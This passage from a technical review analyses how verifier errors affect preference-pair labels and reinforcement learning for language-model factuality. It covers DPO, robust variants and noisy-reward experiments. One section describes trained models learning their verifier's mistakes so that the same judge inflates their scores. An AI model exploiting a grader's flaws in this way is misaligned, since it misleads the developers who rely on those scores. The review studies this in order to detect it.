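FActScore graded all four models. This may favour the retrieval-based pairs, which FActScore had also ranked.

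A verifier that ranks responses fairly poorly can still produce useful preference pairs. For their main experiments, Lin and colleagues built a separate verifier, in which a small Llama model compares each claim with ten retrieved passages. They ranked responses by the number of errors it found and compared this ranking with one from human annotations. The Kendall correlation (the share of response pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders) was only 0.34. Without ties, the verifier agreed with the human ranking on about 67% of pairs. This figure is only a rough guide to the accuracy of the training labels, because the test compared responses to different prompts, while training used the best and worst of four responses to the same prompt. DPO on these factuality pairs still raised the FActScore of a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 from 44.7% to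 47.1% on biographies, and from 38.6% to 48.2% on other factual questions.

Xie and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a better verifier adds. They built pairs using Tian and colleagues' recipe, first with Llama-3-8B as the judge and then with FenCE, their fine-tuned version of it. On a benchmark of human-labelled claims, FenCE's balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 66.4% for the original model, so J rose from about 0.33 to 0.49. The trained policy's factual precision rose from 58.5% to 60.9%. FenCE also came with three search tools, so better evidence may account for part of the gain.

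More elaborate scoring can also make the trained model less factual. Lin and colleagues tried skipping sentences with nothing to check, such as "Of course." The classifier that identified these sentences was unreliable, and the model's FActScore on biographies fell from 45.0% to 42.9%.

### From claim errors to the flip rate

The flip rate is the share of preference pairs in which the less factual response is marked as chosen. Measuring it directly requires checking every claim in both responses. For two responses of 25 claims, that would cost $375 per pair at the price Niwa and colleagues paid. A developer who has already audited the verifier can instead estimate the flip rate from its FPR and FNR.

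Suppose responses A and B each contain 25 claims, of which 20 are true in A and 15 in B. The invented verifier accepts 85% of true claims and 20% of false ones. On average, it accepts 20 × 0.85 + 5 × 0.20 = 18 claims in A and 15 × 0.85 + 10 × 0.20 = 14.75 in B. The expected gap of 3.25 is J times the true gap of five.

The actual gap varies around this value. If a verdict is right or wrong with fixed probability, independently of every other verdict, each true claim adds FNR × (1 − FNR) = 0.1275 to the variance, and each false claim adds FPR × (1 − FPR) = 0.16. The two responses have 35 true claims and 15 false ones between them:

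$$\mathrm{Var}(S_A-S_B)=35\times 0.1275+15\times 0.16\approx 6.86$$

Here *S_A* and *S_B* are the numbers of accepted claims. The standard deviation is the square root of 6.86, or 2.62. The pair is reversed if B has at least one more accepted claim than A. Because the counts are whole numbers, the usual normal approximation places the boundary at −0.5:

$$P(\text{reversed})\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.5-3.25}{2.62}\right)=\Phi(-1.43)\approx 0.08$$

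Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. A tie covers the range from −0.5 to 0.5, which has a probability of about 7%. The verifier therefore puts about 85% of such pairs in the right order, reverses 8% and scores 7% as ties. Dropping the ties leaves a flip rate just above 8%.

A verifier that gets roughly one claim in six wrong thus reverses only one such pair in twelve, because many of its errors offset each other in the total. With longer responses of 50 claims each and the same shares of true claims, it would reverse about 3% of pairs. It makes many more mistakes on close pairs. If A has 20 true claims and B has 19, the expected gap is 0.65 and the verifier reverses 33% of pairs. The flip rate of a whole training set is an average over all its true gaps, so it depends on both the verifier and how much the policy's responses vary.

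### Shared errors

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice, one missing document or misleading page can affect the verdicts on many claims at once, and the effect on the flip rate depends on which responses contain those claims.

Errors cancel when both responses contain the same claim and it receives the same verdict in each. If A and B share ten true claims, any that the verifier wrongly rejects lower both scores equally. The expected gap stays at 3.25, the standard deviation falls to 2.08, and the share of reversed pairs drops from 8% to about 4%. The developer should check each distinct claim once per prompt and reuse the verdict, because separate runs can give different results.

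A consistent bias can also cancel out when responses are compared, even if it makes every score less accurate. For their retrieval-free method, Tian and colleagues tested two ways of judging whether answers were equivalent. Simple word matching missed many equivalent answers, while GPT-3.5 was closer to the truth on average but made mistakes in both directions. With maximum confidence as the score, the biography model trained using word matching got 84.0% of facts correct, compared with 79.4% for the one trained using GPT-3.5. The researchers suspect that word matching's consistent underestimates preserved the order of the responses, while GPT-3.5's mixed errors changed it.

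A missing source can distort the comparison even when it affects both responses. Suppose the search misses a key document about the subject and the FNR doubles to 0.30 for both A and B. A has more true claims, so it loses more of them. The expected gap shrinks to 2.5, and the verifier reverses about 17% of pairs.

Errors that affect many claims in only one response do the most damage. Suppose all ten of B's false claims describe a namesake. The verifier finds the namesake's page 20% of the time and accepts all ten claims, and otherwise rejects them all. The FPR is still 0.20, so an audit that reports only average rates would look the same. But B nearly always wins when all ten claims are accepted, so the verifier would reverse about 20% of such pairs instead of 8%.

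### Which pairs to keep

Tian and colleagues kept every pair except ties. Many later developers keep only pairs whose scores differ by some minimum amount, since a large gap is less likely to come from scattered errors. The table shows the effect of requiring a gap of at least four accepted claims, using the invented verifier and assuming independent errors. In every row, A has 20 true claims out of 25.

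| True claims in B | Reversed before filtering | Tied before filtering | Pairs kept with a gap of four | Reversed among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 33% | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| 15 | 8% | 7% | 47% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 87% | Under 0.1% |

In the running example, the filter discards about half the data and removes nearly all the reversals. It lowers the reversal rate much less among close pairs, although it keeps few of them. It also does little about correlated errors. In the namesake example, about 19% of the pairs that pass the filter are still reversed because one wrong page creates a gap large enough to pass, so raising the threshold is not a substitute for fixing the search.

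*TUR-DPO* (2026), which weights preference pairs by their uncertainty, reports 72% human agreement with its labels at the lowest margins and 90% at the highest. The remaining 10% at the highest margins could be errors that a margin cannot remove, or disagreements among the people who checked the labels.

Published thresholds vary. Chen and colleagues take the pair with the widest gap for each prompt and require a difference in precision above 0.1, which is at least three claims out of 25. They also require similar lengths, because DPO otherwise trains the model to write shorter answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule for general helpfulness. A judge model scores four responses, and the developers pair the best with the worst if their scores differ by at least 2 and neither is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Liu and colleagues also control for coverage,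 so that a response cannot win simply by leaving things out.

The exact rule may matter less than these differences suggest. Lin and colleagues compared pairing the best and worst of four responses with using every pair whose scores differed by at least 0.2. The first rule produced 3,315 pairs and the second 5,126, but the resulting models had nearly the same FActScores on biographies, 44.9% and 45.0%. Under both rules, they discarded pairs in which one response followed the instruction much better than the other, so that the remaining pairs would differ mainly in factuality.

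Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest tends to exaggerate their difference in factuality, because chance verifier errors often raise the highest score and lower the lowest. Suppose the policy writes ten responses to a prompt, each with 20 true claims out of 25. The number of accepted claims in each response has a standard deviation of 1.83, so the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 5.6 claims on average. Most such pairs would pass a filter that requires a four-claim gap, even though the responses are equally factual. With 32 responses, the number Gu and colleagues sampled for each question, the average difference would be about 7.6 claims. These pairs do not count as flipped, but they train the policy only on whatever made the verifier's verdicts differ. The minimum gap should therefore grow with the number of responses.

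A score can also be good at finding the best response and still produce poor pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) makes the formal point that DPO depends on the score only through the pairs, so success at selecting responses does not guarantee good training data. Suppose a verifier always identifies the best of four responses but orders the other three at random. It would always choose the right response to show a user. But if the developer trains on all six pairs, the three that include the best response are correct and, on average, half of the other three are reversed, for a flip rate of 25%. Pairing only the best response with the one it ranks last would avoid these reversals.

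### Swapping a pair or dropping it

Some preference data sets already have labels from people or models that judged each response's overall quality. These labels can favour a fluent false answer over a plain true one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose F-DPO, which corrects such pairs instead of discarding them. They had GPT-4o-mini label every response in an existing data set as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen response was hallucinated and the rejected one factual, they swapped the two. If both had the same label, they kept the original preference.

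The effect of a wrong label depends on the pair. Suppose a labeller accepts 20% of hallucinated responses as factual and rejects 15% of factual ones. These are the invented verifier's error rates, applied here to whole responses. If it labels the two responses independently, it would swap these shares of pairs:

| True state of the pair | Share swapped | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response hallucinated, rejected one factual | 68% | Corrects the pair |
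| Chosen response factual, rejected one hallucinated | 3% | Reverses a correct pair |
| Both factual | 13% | Reverses a preference based on other qualities |
| Both hallucinated | 16% | Reverses a preference based on other qualities |

When a pair contains one factual and one hallucinated response, swapping reverses a correct order only if both labels are wrong, so it is fairly safe for factuality. Among these pairs, swapping corrects more than it spoils if more than about 4% were in the wrong order to begin with. It mostly harms helpfulness and clarity, because one wrong label is enough to reverse a pair of equally factual responses. Dropping the pairs instead would avoid these reversals but lose the corrections. A developer who cares about factuality as well as helpfulness and clarity could swap a pair when the labeller is confident about both responses and drop it otherwise.

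Whole-response labels become less reliable as responses get longer. If the invented verifier called a response hallucinated whenever it rejected at least one claim, it would mislabel 98% of entirely true responses with 25 claims. GPT-4o-mini judged each response as a whole, but it was also told to mark an answer as hallucinated for any error, or for being vague, incomplete or unverifiable. It could therefore easily mislabel true but incomplete answers.

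F-DPO also changes the loss for pairs with one factual and one hallucinated response. It subtracts a constant λ, which Chaduvula and colleagues set to 100, from the difference between the two responses:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\lambda\,]\big)$$

In ordinary DPO, the updates weaken as the policy comes to favour the chosen response. With β at 0.1, the factor that scales each update falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 once *h*(*y_w*) exceeds *h*(*y_l*) by 20. With λ at 100, the factor is still almost 1 at that point. Correctly labelled and mislabelled pairs therefore both have a stronger effect, and the policy keeps learning from a wrong label long after ordinary DPO would have mostly stopped.

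The researchers tested the two changes separately on five models. For three of these models, the table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini rated as hallucinated after training.

| Model | Ordinary DPO | Swapping only | λ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Swapping alone helped all five models, but λ usually helped more. The researchers also tried dropping the 10,000 pairs, out of 45,000, in which both responses were hallucinated. They recommend keeping these pairs, but dropping them raised the hallucination rate for only three of the five models and lowered it for the other two.

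### Training on selected sentences

Even a correctly ordered pair contains misleading material. In the running example, the chosen response has five false claims and the rejected one has 15 true claims. DPO treats each response as a whole, so it promotes the five false claims and penalises the 15 true ones.

Mask-DPO avoids much of this by training on selected sentences. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its sentences, so *h*(*y*) is a sum as well, with one term *h*(*s*) for each sentence *s*. Gu and colleagues keep only the terms for accepted sentences in the chosen response and for flagged sentences, meaning those the verifier does not accept, in the rejected response:

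$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{s\,\in\,y_w,\ \text{accepted}}h(s)\;-\sum_{s\,\in\,y_l,\ \text{flagged}}h(s)\Big]\Big)$$

The remaining sentences stay in the text as context for later ones, but the loss does not reward or penalise them. To label the sentences, Gu and colleagues used ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations. It flags sentences that contradict the reference material and sentences that the material cannot verify. The effect of a wrong verdict depends on which response contains the sentence:

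| Wrong verdict | In the chosen response | In the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| False sentence accepted | Training raises its probability | Training ignores it |
| True sentence flagged | Training ignores it | Training lowers its probability |

Half of the possible mistakes therefore only waste data. Suppose each claim in the running example is a separate sentence. On average, the invented verifier accepts 17 true sentences and one false one in the chosen response, and flags eight false sentences and 2.25 true ones in the rejected response. The loss would push 3.25 of these roughly 28 sentences in the wrong direction, compared with 20 of 50 under ordinary DPO.

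Masking also makes the order of the pair less important. If the verifier reverses A and B, the loss still promotes accepted sentences and penalises flagged ones, so most of the updates remain correct. In ordinary DPO, a reversed pair trains the model to prefer the worse response.

The advantage shrinks as the policy improves. When 90% of the policy's claims are true, 63% of the claims that the hypothetical verifier rejects are also true, so most of the sentences that Mask-DPO penalises would be true. A developer who trains in several rounds should check a sample of flagged sentences before each round, and could stop penalising them when too many are true.

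### Which judge scored the results

A model can learn its verifier's mistakes and then score well when the same verifier grades it. Each of these three methods used the same verifier to label its training data and to produce a headline result, so a second verifier is needed to show how much of the gain is real. The table gives scores before and after training.

| Method and model | Judge that labelled the data | Its score | Second measure | Its score |
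|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune, Llama-1-7B, biographies | FActScore | 66.9% → 92.1% | Human raters | 58.2% → 84.6% |
| Mask-DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | ANAH-v2 | 49.2% → 77.5% | FActScore | 19.4% → 25.6% |
| F-DPO, Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini | 7.80 → 8.84 out of 10 | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 50.0% → 58.5% |

FactTune has the strongest support. Human raters found a gain of 26 points on biographies, about the same as the gain in FActScore. On medical questions, they found a smaller gain than the automatic scoring did. The raters checked each biography against a Wikipedia article, so their verdicts would share any errors that came from the article.

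Mask-DPO raised the score by 28 points under ANAH-v2 but by only 6 under FActScore. Masking added 9 points over ordinary DPO under ANAH-v2 and 2 under FActScore. If both judges had fixed error rates and measured the same quantity, these results would be consistent only if FActScore's J on these answers were at most about 0.22. That is possible, since FActScore accepted so few claims. But ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, so its own mistakes may have inflated its result, a risk Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The two scores also count different things, because ANAH-v2 labels sentences and FActScore splits them into smaller facts.

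Mask-DPO raised the model's FActScore on biographies, which were not part of its training, from 30.3% to 39.4%. Training the same model with FactTune instead raised the score to 38.0%. With Mask-DPO, the number of correct facts per biography also fell from 16.8 to 12.2, so part of the higher precision came from writing less.

Chaduvula and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be extremely strict when labelling the training data, but not to be a harsh critic when grading the trained models. Its grades correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers, which supports the grading but does not test the strict labels. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, has its own reference answers and provides a more independent check. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the scores GPT-4o-mini gave fell slightly, from 8.88 to 8.83 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 8.48 to 8.33 for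 Qwen3-8B. The scores were already high and had little room to improve, but they are no evidence that the large gains on the researchers' own test set extend to ordinary requests.

Some of GPT-4o-mini's factuality grades also reflected whether an answer was harmful. One test prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO complied, and GPT-4o-mini gave its answer 1 out of 10 for factuality on the grounds that it promoted illegal and unethical actions. The F-DPO model declined and received 9. Declining may well be the better response, but a higher grade for it is not evidence that the model makes fewer false claims.

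## What random labelling errors do to the trained model

When one response has 20 true claims out of 25 and the other has 15, the hypothetical verifier reverses the labels on about 8% of pairs. The harm depends on whether these reversals are scattered or share a cause. Scattered errors are easier to study, because a researcher can take preference data with trusted labels and flip each label with the same probability ε, whatever the prompt or the responses. As long as ε is below one half, correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of pair, so the flips mostly slow learning and weaken the policy's final preferences.

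### How flips change the DPO optimum

Suppose an ideal labeller would prefer response A to response B with probability *q*. If A clearly has more true claims and the labels concern only factuality, *q* is close to 1. After the flips, A appears as the chosen response if the labeller preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or if the labeller preferred B and the label flipped. The probability of seeing A chosen is therefore:

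$$q_\varepsilon = q(1-\varepsilon)+(1-q)\,\varepsilon=(1-2\varepsilon)\,q+\varepsilon$$

DPO treats σ(β[*h*(A) − *h*(B)]) as the policy's probability that A is better. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, proved that DPO's average loss is smallest when this probability equals *q*_ε. Solving for the log-ratio gap gives:

$$h(A)-h(B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{q_\varepsilon}{1-q_\varepsilon}$$

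With *q* = 1 and no flips, the right-hand side is infinite, so DPO would widen the gap for as long as training lasted. Any flips at all make the best gap finite:

| Flip rate | Average update at the start, relative to clean labels | Optimal gap for *q* = 1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 46 |
| 8% | 0.84 | 24 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 14 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 8.5 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 4.1 |

A gap of 24 is still a strong preference. If each response has 300 words and they share the gap equally, training has made each word in A about 4% more likely and each word in B about 4% less likely. The gap shrinks less when the preference is less certain. At a flip rate of 8%, the optimal gap falls from 22 to 16 for *q* = 0.9 and from 4.1 to 3.4 for *q* = 0.6, but the order stays correct in every case.

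The middle column follows from how DPO weights its updates. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5. The flipped pairs, a share ε of the total, cancel an equal share of correct ones, which leaves 1 − 2ε of the clean update. As the policy learns the correct order, correctly labelled pairs lose weight and flipped pairs gain it. At a gap of 24, a correct pair has a weight of 0.08 and a flipped one 0.92, so each flipped pair has 11.5 times the effect on the update. At a flip rate of 8%, correct pairs are 11.5 times as common, so the two effects cancel and the gap stops growing.

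### Why training can still fit the wrong pairs

This balance assumes that the policy is trained on the same comparison many times, with a new label each time. A real data set usually contains each pair once, with one label. The loss on a flipped pair keeps falling as the policy prefers the worse response more strongly, and a large model can memorise that pair without changing its preferences elsewhere. It could then fit both the correct and the flipped pairs, and the optimum in the table would no longer describe the result.

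DPO's weighting makes this more likely, because flipped pairs supply much of the remaining update once the policy has learned the general pattern. Liang and colleagues warn that this weighting can amplify the noise. They also show that a developer cannot reliably remove flipped pairs by discarding those with the highest loss. Suppose the flip rate is 30% and an ideal labeller would agree with the correct order 60% of the time on each of two pairs, one flipped and one clean. The flipped pair is guaranteed to have the higher DPO loss only if the policy's preference probabilities are already within 4 percentage points of their optimum. Few policies are that close partway through training, when filtering would be most useful.

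Stopping training early limits memorisation, because a model generally learns patterns shared by many pairs before it fits the exceptions. Most of the experiments below used a single epoch (one pass through the data), so they are weak evidence about longer runs.

### A loss that corrects for a known flip rate

If the developer knows the flip rate, the loss can compensate for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed the following loss, where ℓ(*w*, *l*) is the ordinary DPO loss with the labels as given and ℓ(*l*, *w*) is the loss with the two responses swapped:

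$$\hat{\ell}(w,l)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l)-\varepsilon\,\ell(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why it works, let *L* be the DPO loss under the correct label and *L′* the loss under the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the numerator is (1 − ε)*L* − ε*L′*. With probability ε it is wrong and the numerator is (1 − ε)*L′* − ε*L*. On average, the *L′* terms cancel and the numerator is (1 − 2ε)*L*. Dividing by the denominator, 1 − 2ε, gives *L*, so on average the policy trains on the loss for correct labels.

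The correction limits the weight of a flipped pair relative to a correct one. In ordinary DPO, this ratio grows without limit as the policy improves. With the corrected loss at ε = 0.20, it approaches 4 but never exceeds it. There are four correct pairs for every flipped one, so the correct pairs together always outweigh the flipped ones. An older method, conservative DPO, adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it. This discourages overconfidence but shrinks the learned preferences further. At a 20% flip rate and *q* = 1, its optimal gap is about 7.5, compared with 14 for ordinary DPO.

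Chowdhury and colleagues also bounded the difference between the average reward of the best possible policy and that of the trained one. For *n* preference pairs and a policy with *d* parameters, the bound is of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

To match the bound for *n*₀ clean pairs, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε) × √(*d*/*n*) to equal √(*d*/*n*₀). Squaring both sides gives *n* = *n*₀/(1 − 2ε)². The developer therefore needs 1.4 times as many pairs at an 8% flip rate, 2.8 times as many at 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

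These factors suggest that filtering out uncertain pairs discards useful information when errors are random. Without a filter, 1,000 of the running example's pairs yield about 930 after ties are removed, with a flip rate just above 8%. By the formula, they are equivalent to about 650 clean pairs. Requiring a gap of four accepted claims leaves 470 pairs with about 1% reversed, equivalent to about 450 clean pairs. The unfiltered set is therefore more informative, provided that the developer uses the corrected loss and knows ε.

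The bound rests on strong assumptions. The logarithm of the policy's probabilities must be a linear function of fixed features, apart from normalisation, which is not true when all of a language model's weights are trainable. The starting policy must cover those features well, and the flip rate must be known and the same for every pair. In their experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues tuned ε by cross-validation, but a developer who has audited the verifier could instead calculate it from the FPR and FNR. It is safer to set ε slightly too low, which leaves some of the noise in place, than too high, which exaggerates every preference. If the overestimate is large enough, the best gap becomes infinite even for pairs on which an ideal labeller would sometimes disagree.

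The correction also works only on average. On a single pair, the corrected loss keeps falling as the gap widens in the labelled direction, however wide it already is, so the loss itself doesn't prevent the model from memorising a flipped pair.

### Experiments with flipped preference labels

Early experiments matched the predicted slowdown. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, flipped 10% or 30% of the labels in a film-review task. After one epoch, the policy had moved less from the reference model than with clean labels, and its reward had risen more slowly. With 40% flipped, lowering β did not restore the lost performance.

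Their method, Dr. DPO, needs no estimate of the flip rate. It gives less weight to pairs whose label has a low probability under the policy, and a constant β′ controls the size of the reduction. If β′ is 1, each pair's usual weight is multiplied by the policy's probability for the label. At a gap of 24, a correct pair then has a relative weight of 0.08 × 0.92 and a flipped one 0.92 × 0.08. These weights are equal, so the more common label determines the direction of training.

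ROPO, Liang and colleagues' method, also reduces the weight of pairs that strongly contradict the policy, and it alternates training with removing the pairs with the highest loss. On three data sets, with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B as the policies, its win rate fell by at most 4% when 40% of the labels were flipped.

Two newer methods learn more about each pair during training. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each pair's log-ratio gap with a running average. A gap well above the average suggests that the label is correct, a gap well below it suggests that the label is flipped, and a gap near it suggests a tie. The method mixes three losses in proportion to this evidence: ordinary DPO, DPO with the order reversed, and a loss that discourages any preference. It starts with ordinary DPO because the gaps carry little information at first.

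The researchers flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for one epoch. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each trained model's answers to those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels:

| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
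| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

The test set, Vicuna, has only 80 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. This probably explains why two methods appear to improve when the flip rate rises from 10% to 20%. The comparison does not include ordinary DPO trained on the flipped labels, so it doesn't show how much the flips lower performance without any correction. Robust DPO is usually called rDPO, but Cho and colleagues cite a different 2024 paper for this baseline, so it may not be the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues proposed.

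Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to assign a weight to each pair. They translate the prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the network so that the policy prefers the same response under both wordings. This requires no trusted labels. They tested it with Llama-2-7B at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, for one epoch, on summaries of Reddit posts and on a set of helpful and harmless dialogues. GPT-5.1 compared answers to 800 prompts with those from standard DPO:

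| Method | Summaries, win rate at 20%, 30% and 40% flipped | Dialogues, win rate at 20%, 30% and 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 14%, 11%, 11% | 19%, 14%, 13% |
| Robust DPO | 45%, 54%, 52% | 45%, 50%, 41% |
| Dr. DPO | 55%, 61%, 50% | 61%, 61%, 40% |
| Learned weights | 62%, 61%, 61% | 65%, 74%, 41% |

The comparisons allowed ties, so a win rate below 50% can still mean more wins than losses. Every method won more often than it lost except conservative DPO, which had more losses than wins in every setting. This is consistent with conservative DPO's smaller optimal gap.

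Much of the benefit seems to come from simply weighting each pair by the policy's own probability for its label. Qu and colleagues also tested this fixed weight on its own. On summaries with a flip rate of 30%, it did about as well as the learned network, with a win rate of 61.5%. Its win rate was only 55% at a flip rate of 20%, and 49% at 40%. The network also became worse at distinguishing flipped pairs from correct ones as flips became more common. On summaries with a flip rate of 20%, correct pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On dialogues with a flip rate of 40%, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

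Dr. DPO, ROPO, PLC-DPO and the learned weights all use the policy's current preferences as evidence about whether a label is correct. This is reasonable when flips are random, because the policy learns the majority pattern and the flipped labels contradict it. In factuality training, though, the most valuable labels may be those that contradict the policy. If the policy strongly prefers 1902 as Marten's birth year, a correct label favouring 1904 looks like a flip, and PLC-DPO might reverse it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their signal may fail when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors.

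### Why average online learning scales with J

Flipped pairs are a special case of a more general result. If a label is wrong with probability ε whichever response is better, both error rates equal ε and Youden's J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor that slows DPO at the start of training. In online reinforcement learning, the verifier scores responses directly and its two error rates can differ, so J replaces 1 − 2ε.

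In the simplest case, each response is either correct or wrong, and the verifier gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The average rewards for correct and wrong responses differ by J, just as the average verdicts on true and false claims do. If the training method only subtracts the group's average reward, the average update is exactly J times the update a perfect verifier would produce.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on how many responses the verifier accepts. Rad and colleagues derived the resulting difference in average advantage *Â*. If *p* is the share of the policy's responses that are correct and *a* is the share that the verifier accepts, it is:

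$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\mid\text{wrong}]=\frac{J}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}},\qquad a=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,p$$

Suppose the invented verifier judges whole responses with its usual error rates. When half the responses are correct, the difference in average advantage between correct and incorrect responses is 1.30, compared with 2.00 for a perfect verifier. The ratio is 0.65, the same as J. When 90% are correct, the difference is 1.58 compared with 3.33, a ratio of only 0.47. A perfect verifier now gives 90% of responses the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it increases the difference. The noisy verifier still rejects 21.5% of responses, most of them correct, which keeps the standard deviation larger. Random errors therefore slow GRPO more as the policy improves, even if J does not change.

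Rad and colleagues used this result to predict the course of training. If J is above zero, the share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. By their estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, wrong responses come to dominate. The prediction assumes that the policy sometimes produces a correct response, since training cannot reinforce one that never appears.

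The eventual recovery depends on having no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Many developers use such a penalty, and the policy then settles where the pull of the reward balances that of the reference. A smaller J weakens the reward's pull, so noise also lowers the final accuracy. DPO, whose gap is finite under flipped labels, behaves similarly.

### Testing the prediction on code

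Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the verdicts at random, with separate rates for correct and wrong programs. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with groups of eight programs per problem and no penalty for diverging from the reference model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

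| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at a J of zero, as predicted. Training with the verifier whose J was 0.7, which resembles the invented one, produced 73% of the improvement that perfect verdicts did. The limit on response length may also have contributed to the collapse at −0.1. Responses that exceeded it received a reward of zero even if they were correct, and Rad and colleagues suggest that this added false negatives as the model deteriorated. The experiment ended while accuracy was still rising at positive J, so it supports the claim about speed better than the claim that every run would eventually reach the same accuracy.

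With J fixed at 0.3, false negatives did less damage than false positives, by 1.4 points, or about eight validation problems. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their formula for late training, in which the error rate after *t* steps falls in proportion to 1/*t*² if there are no false negatives and 1/*t* if there are some. But that formula predicts a faster fall for the verifier with only false positives, which did worse.

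The advantage formula offers a better explanation. When 13% of programs are correct, it gives a difference of 1.55 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives. With groups of eight, and assuming that all problems are equally hard, the first verifier's lead shrinks to about 25%, because it would reject every program in nearly three quarters of groups and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. When more than half the responses are correct, the formula gives the larger difference to the verifier with only false positives. None of Rad and colleagues' runs came near that point, so their result does not establish that random false positives are worse for a policy that is already mostly right.

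Another controlled study, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), flipped either correct or wrong verdicts at random while training an OLMo model and a Qwen model. Both kinds of noise delayed training but led to similar final performance. Some false positives that depended on a feature of the response led to much worse outcomes.

Tolerance of labelling errors also varies by model and training method. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study they review, independent flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That study used a fixed number of epochs and a penalty for diverging from the reference model, but not the usual limit on the size of each update.

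The developer can try to correct online rewards too. Cai and colleagues propose a backward correction, which uses both error rates to recover an unbiased reward, and a forward correction, which needs only the FNR. The backward correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero, and the forward one worked better under heavy noise. They apply both after GRPO standardises the rewards, because standardising cancels any constant shift or rescaling and so would undo a correction made earlier. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, the gain over an ordinary rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

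### A grid that cannot separate the two error types

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and validated it on 90. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share passed. In their main experiment, they flipped all the results for whole groups of responses. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average validation reward late in training stayed within one point of the clean baseline of 0.890. The 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 better, so a modest loss is possible. At 30%, the reward was two points below the baseline.

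Flipping a whole group is an unusually mild error. It exactly reverses every advantage in the group, so if 20% of groups are flipped, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Flipping responses individually can scramble their order within a group. The best validation reward was 0.900 without noise. At a 10% flip rate, it was 0.891 when whole groups were flipped and 0.864 when individual responses were. A fact-checker that errs on different claims in different responses is closer to flipping individual responses.

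Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, over a grid of 25 settings with both rates between 5% and 50%. Each cell comes from the same single random seed. The table compares the best validation rewards for some pairs of settings in which the two rates trade places:

| The two rates | Higher rate is the FPR | Higher rate is the FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 30% | 0.905 | 0.900 |
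| 5% and 50% | 0.878 | 0.896 |
| 15% and 50% | 0.886 | 0.860 |
| 30% and 40% | 0.875 | 0.895 |
| 30% and 50% | 0.864 | 0.888 |

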